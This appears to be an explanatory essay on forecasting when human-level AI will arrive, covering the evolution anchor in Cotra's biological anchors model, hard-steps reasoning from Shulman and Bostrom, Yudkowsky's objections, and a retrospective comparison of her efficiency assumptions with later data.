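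The intelligence of animals outside our own line of descent is one such fact. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours much later, are also very intelligent. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness is evidence that evolving tool use from a simple nervous system does not require extreme luck.

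This evidence is incomplete. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and the worm-like ancestor may have had some hidden feature that made later intelligence possible. No other living species has reached the human level either, but we can infer little from this, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

The timing of evolution provides a second kind of evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen within the habitable period T, the chance that the last one happens by time t is

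(t / T)ⁿ

About 4.4 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years have passed. If intelligence required seven lucky steps, 21% of the planets where it evolved would have reached it as early as Earth did. With 20 steps the share falls to about 1%, and with 100 to about one in five billion. So intelligence probably didn't need a long series of lucky steps. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

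The formula limits the number of lucky steps, but not how lucky each one was. Planets where intelligence evolved would show much the same timing whether a step normally took ten billion years or a trillion. But engineers can skip some steps that evolution could not. If the hard part was the first neuron, they may already have got past it with artificial neurons, unless these leave out something important. Luck therefore most threatens the upper limit if it came after the first neurons, and the octopus evidence is most useful for that period.

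### Between all of evolution and one brain

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue with imagined opponents, one of whom calculates that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that this figure was always going to overestimate the computation needed, because researchers find more efficient methods as they learn more.

Another imagined opponent, who speaks for Open Philanthropy, asks whether Cotra's forecast is at least a soft upper limit. The opponent argues that calling an estimate too high means accepting that the method behind it would work. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that", but he separates his two claims: biological estimates tell us very little about when AI will arrive, and his own view of AI suggests that it will arrive sooner than Cotra forecast.

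He dismisses biological estimates mainly because brains and computers use resources in very different ways. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts. This is a good objection to limits taken from a single brain, since companies now train models in data centres that use millions of times as much power. But it is weaker against the evolution anchor, which measures a search that engineers could perhaps repeat, whereas nobody knows how to repeat what a brain does with 20 watts.

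For people who insist on biological anchors, Yudkowsky suggests using two, the computation used by all of evolution and the computation needed to run one brain. He imagines giving researchers in 1960 an unlimited computer. They knew so little about intelligence that their quickest way to build it might have been a huge tournament among random programs, taking 10⁴³ operations. He estimates that gradient descent has since lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, towards that of one brain, and that later discoveries will lower it further. He thinks both anchors are bad, and warns against using the movement between them to predict dates.

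Cotra's model has a similar structure. It puts the computation used in one human lifetime of learning near the bottom of its range and evolution's computation at the top, and the requirements fall gradually as methods improve. The main difference is over whether anyone can estimate how fast they will fall.

### How the forecast fared

Cotra's errors on that point turned out to be large. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, he judges the 2052 date about twenty years too late, though most of the model's other assumptions held up.

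Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mostly on one study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. In later data, the improvement was about 200% a year. Together with faster growth in computing, this made effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better methods) grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

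The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to the error. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a human brain working on tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The rate of growth matters far more. Effective computation takes about 1.8 years to grow tenfold at 3.6-fold a year, and just under one year at 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, growth would cover the ten-thousandfold gap between the two published sizes of the evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁵, in only about four years. These times hold only while the growth lasts, and spending on computers can't multiply every year for decades.

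Alexander also gives Yudkowsky partial credit. The new kind of method that Yudkowsky expected to upset the forecast had not appeared by early 2026, but his view that Cotra's dates were too late looks right so far.

None of this tests the upper limit, because no training run has used anywhere near as much computation as evolution. If a company builds human-level AI with 10³⁰ FLOP, the limit will have been correct, but a hundred billion times higher than the computation used, which is too high to help predict the date.
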